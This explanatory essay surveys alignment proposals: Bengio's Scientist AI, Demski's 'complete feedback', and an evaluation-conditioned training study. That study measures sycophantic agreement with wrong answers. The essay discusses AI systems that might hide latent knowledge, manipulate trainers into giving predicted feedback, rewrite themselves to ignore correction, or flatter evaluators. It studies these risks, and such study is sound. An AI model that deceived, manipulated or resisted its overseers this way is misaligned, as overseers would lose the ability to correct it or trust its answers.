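Suppose a new drug has a 50% chance of being safe. Its maker will call it safe 95% of the time whether it is or not. An independent reviewer will call it safe 90% of the time if it is, and 20% of the time if it isn't. If both call it safe, the reviewer's statement raises the probability that the drug is safe to 82%, and the maker's has no effect on it. The probability that the maker's next leaflet calls the drug safe is still 95%. Ordinary training on text teaches a model to predict what the leaflet will say. Scientist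 AI is supposed to estimate both the probability that the drug is safe and the probability that the leaflet says so, and to keep the two separate.

Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions, so it should have no incentive to steer events. If several predictions would each be self-fulfilling, a separate program chooses between them by rules that people can inspect.

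#### Statements that nobody can observe

Bengio and colleagues treat a statement as observable if people may observe it directly or could in principle deduce it from what they observe. They argue that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor's answers of "true", "false" or "unknown" can match the ideal posterior almost exactly for observable statements whose truth follows from the data.

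A person's intentions can't be observed directly, so the data may never show whether an engineer meant to mislead an inspector. Bengio and colleagues ask about the probability instead. "Given the data, there is less than a 5% chance that the engineer meant to mislead the inspector" is a mathematical statement, so it is either true or false. If the predictor's estimates are within two percentage points of the posterior probability, any estimate below 3% confirms the statement.

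This guarantees that the probability is right given the data and the prior, but the engineer may still have meant to mislead the inspector. Two Scientist AIs with the priors of the two doctors at the clinic would converge to prevalences of 28% and 42%. Both would match their posteriors perfectly, but at least one would be wrong about the disease's prevalence. More computing power brings the predictor closer to its posterior, but getting the posterior closer to the truth requires better data or a better prior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken, and they define safety relative to it.

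#### Does "X is true" keep its meaning?

The design also needs "X is true" to mean what people think it means, including in subjects where the data contain few direct measurements. For this, Bengio and colleagues rely on two premises that they call empirical and don't claim to have proved. One is that facts about the world will be central to the best explanations of the data. The other is that the system's understanding of factual statements will carry over to subjects where it has seen mostly claims.

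The main argument is that facts make for simple explanations. If a compound is poisonous, that one fact explains warnings by many authors in many languages, as well as laboratory measurements and hospital records. A variable with some other meaning would probably fit only part of this evidence.

This is convincing for poisons, because measurements would expose a variable that really meant "people believe the compound is poisonous". It is less convincing where there are no measurements and people tend to make the same mistakes, because what people believe then explains what they write at least as well as the truth does. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether the system answers consistently across paraphrases and translations, and whether it distinguishes facts from claims. Such tests could catch many failures, but a system that consistently reported what well-informed people believe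 might pass most of them.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that the meaning of the latent variables might drift, a possible problem that he couldn't completely rule out. He also said that the design doesn't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the system might know things and not reveal them. He claims that its confident answers can still be trusted, and that this is enough for safety if people refuse any action that the system isn't confident is harmless. The 2026 paper likewise says that the design only partly addresses the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since the predictor could hold beliefs that it never puts into words.

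### Letting trainers correct any belief

Scientist AI has to learn the meaning of "X is true" mostly from indirect evidence. The AI researcher Abram Demski has proposed what he calls complete feedback, meaning that trainers should be able to correct a system's belief about any proposition, whether or not anyone can observe it.

With partial feedback, trainers can correct only some propositions, such as what a camera will show or how much reward an action will earn. The system uses other propositions as latent variables to explain these. Demski argues that this always leaves some bad hypotheses that trainers cannot reject. In reinforcement learning, for example, no reward can count against the hypothesis that whatever gets rewarded is good, because every reward fits it. Training on people's answers can't rule out the human simulator for the same reason. With complete feedback, trainers could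 tell the system that these hypotheses are false. They wouldn't need to know whether a particular diamond was in the vault to reject the general claim that it is there whenever people think so.

Demski describes the idea in terms of logical induction, a theoretical method in which imaginary traders bet on statements and the market prices serve as probabilities. Traders who bet well gain money and influence. Trainers would give feedback by adding any trader they chose. If the system expected the trainers to say soon that it should stay still, it would stay still at once.

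A system like this might manipulate its trainers into giving the feedback it predicts. It therefore needs a concept of legitimate feedback, and must learn not to trust feedback it would get by manipulation. Demski presents complete feedback as necessary for safety but far from sufficient, because trainers still have to recognise and reject manipulative hypotheses.

In the discussion of the proposal, one reader asked for the mathematics and asked how adding a trader counts as feedback. Another objected that logical induction is about beliefs, whereas the usual aim of correcting an AI is to change what it wants. This critic thought it would be odd to measure control over an AI by whether its trainers can make it believe that the sky is green, and warned that a system that constantly learns to predict the world more accurately may undo its trainers' edits, such as false beliefs about bioweapons.

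Demski replied that training for accuracy doesn't rule out hidden goals either, since a system can learn to use its predictions as actions. The two agreed that when several predictions would each come true if made, as with the robot in the burning building, the choice between them has to depend on something other than accuracy.

The warning that later learning may undo edits applies most when trainers want the system to believe something false. If a correction is true, later evidence should support it. If no evidence bears on the question, learning won't change the belief, so it won't fix the trainers' mistakes either. Complete feedback lets people enter any correction, but they still have to know which corrections to make.

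Demski leaves two technical questions open. The first is what can be proved about learning in such a system. Solomonoff's method has good guarantees for predicting observations, and complete feedback would need similar guarantees for every proposition. The second is how to stop the system from rewriting itself to ignore feedback it wrongly considers illegitimate, without giving it a reason to manipulate people.

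### Telling the model who is judging

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept that some feedback will be bad and tell the model how bad it is by adding a description of the evaluator to each training example. When people use the model, the description is of a better evaluator than any in training. They hope the model will learn how its behaviour should vary with the evaluator and extend that pattern to the better one.

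In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. Correcting a wrong answer always earned 1 point. Agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how easily the imaginary evaluator was swayed, which the prompt stated. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator could not be swayed at all. They compared it with a model trained without descriptions of the evaluator and one trained with the descriptions in random order.

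| | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No descriptions | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average hides a split. Six of the nine runs with correct descriptions learned to follow them, and the other three stayed sycophantic.

In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on political writing from four slanted points of view, two progressive and two conservative, and labelled each text with its slant. When they asked it for unbiased writing, the model treated the two sides even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model, without any training on the slanted texts, did so in 82.0% of cases, although it refused requests more often. The labels therefore undid only some of the damage from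 biased training. A Claude model graded the results and a related Claude model had written the training texts, so the grades may be biased towards a familiar style.

Both experiments show that a model can sometimes extend a pattern to an evaluator not seen in training. But the researchers knew the right answer to every addition problem and used it to calculate the rewards, and with evaluators who were hard to sway, truthful answers already earned more reward than flattering ones. The SmartVault's owner would have to make the harder request for an answer that would satisfy an evaluator who knew what had happened to the diamond. If every evaluator in training knew less, the model might instead learn to simulate an exceptionally careful person watching the video.
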